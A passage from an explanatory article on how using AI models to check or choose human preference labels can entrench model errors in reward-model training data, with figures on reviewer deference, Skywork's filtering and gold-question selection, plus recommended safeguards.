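Aquilina and colleagues found a similar pattern for psychological distress. When members of a community saw little or no distress in a post, models that anyone can download matched their label only 31% to 44% of the time, mostly because the models rated distress too high. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to rate distress too high on these posts, though Claude Opus 4 was more cautious. People from outside the community rated distress too high about as often as too low (18% and 19% of posts), so their errors partly cancel out across a large dataset. Adding more models won't cancel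 out errors if all the models err in the same direction.

The risk is greatest when a developer uses a model to check the labels that will train its successor. Suppose the current model wrongly classifies old rice as safe once it is reheated. An annotator correctly prefers the answer that says to throw the rice away, and the model flags this label as a mistake. If a reviewer agrees and reverses the label, the new model learns the old model's error.

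If a model suggests a wrong label, reviewers may well accept it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Campero and colleagues in which people relied too heavily on AI suggestions, even incorrect ones. If a model suggests the right label 90% of the time and reviewers accept every suggestion, the final labels are 90% accurate, the same as without reviewers. A company paying reviewers $20,000 a week to check all 60,000 items would then get only the model's labels.

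Reviewers should choose a label before they see the model's, just as they should before seeing an annotator's, at least for flagged items and a small random sample of the rest. Showing them the annotator's and the model's labels without saying which is which would also make it harder to defer to either.

### When a reward model chooses its own test

Skywork's later data shows how a similar circle can form on a much larger scale. After the stage with human checking, the researchers automatically filtered tens of millions of existing preference labels. They kept a label without further checking if their best reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 50%. A label that preferred the friendly rice advice would therefore have gone into the next training set even if the reward model gave that choice a probability only slightly above 50%.

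The researchers had some protection against this. They trained a second reward model only on labels that people had verified, and used it as another filter. During the earlier stage, they had also looked for items on which the reward model disagreed with people, and collected more labels for similar items. When they later reversed rejected labels and added them to the training data, the largest reward model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of the rejected labels were wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

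Gold questions can create the same problem among annotators. If a reward model picks the questions and supplies the answers, people who share its mistakes get better scores. Suppose 40% of a team know about the toxin in rice and the other 60% don't. Everyone is otherwise 90% accurate, but two of the 20 weekly gold questions have the dangerous advice as their answer. With a pass mark of 16, those who know about the toxin fail 23% of the time and the others 4.3%.

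If the company removes everyone who fails and draws a similar set of questions each week, the share of informed annotators on the team falls from 40% to about 22% in four weeks. The new annotators who replace them will have to pass the same questions. The team's labels then train the next reward model, which becomes more confident in the dangerous answer and is more likely to select it for a gold question again. An annotator who copies a chatbot with the same false belief would easily pass these questions and stay on the team.

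To avoid this circularity, researchers need some answers that no model has influenced. They can write part of the gold set themselves, as they would for difficult policy questions, and compare annotators' scores on that part with their scores on the model-chosen part. If someone does well on the human-written questions and badly on the model-chosen ones, the model's answer key is the first thing to check.

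Researchers should also read a random sample of labels on which the annotator and the model agree. In the earlier example, 300 such labels would contain about four mistakes if the model's errors were unrelated to the annotators', and about 17 if the model shared half of the annotators' errors. Reading all 300 would take ten hours. Researchers should judge each item before seeing either label, and look up any factual claims they aren't sure about.
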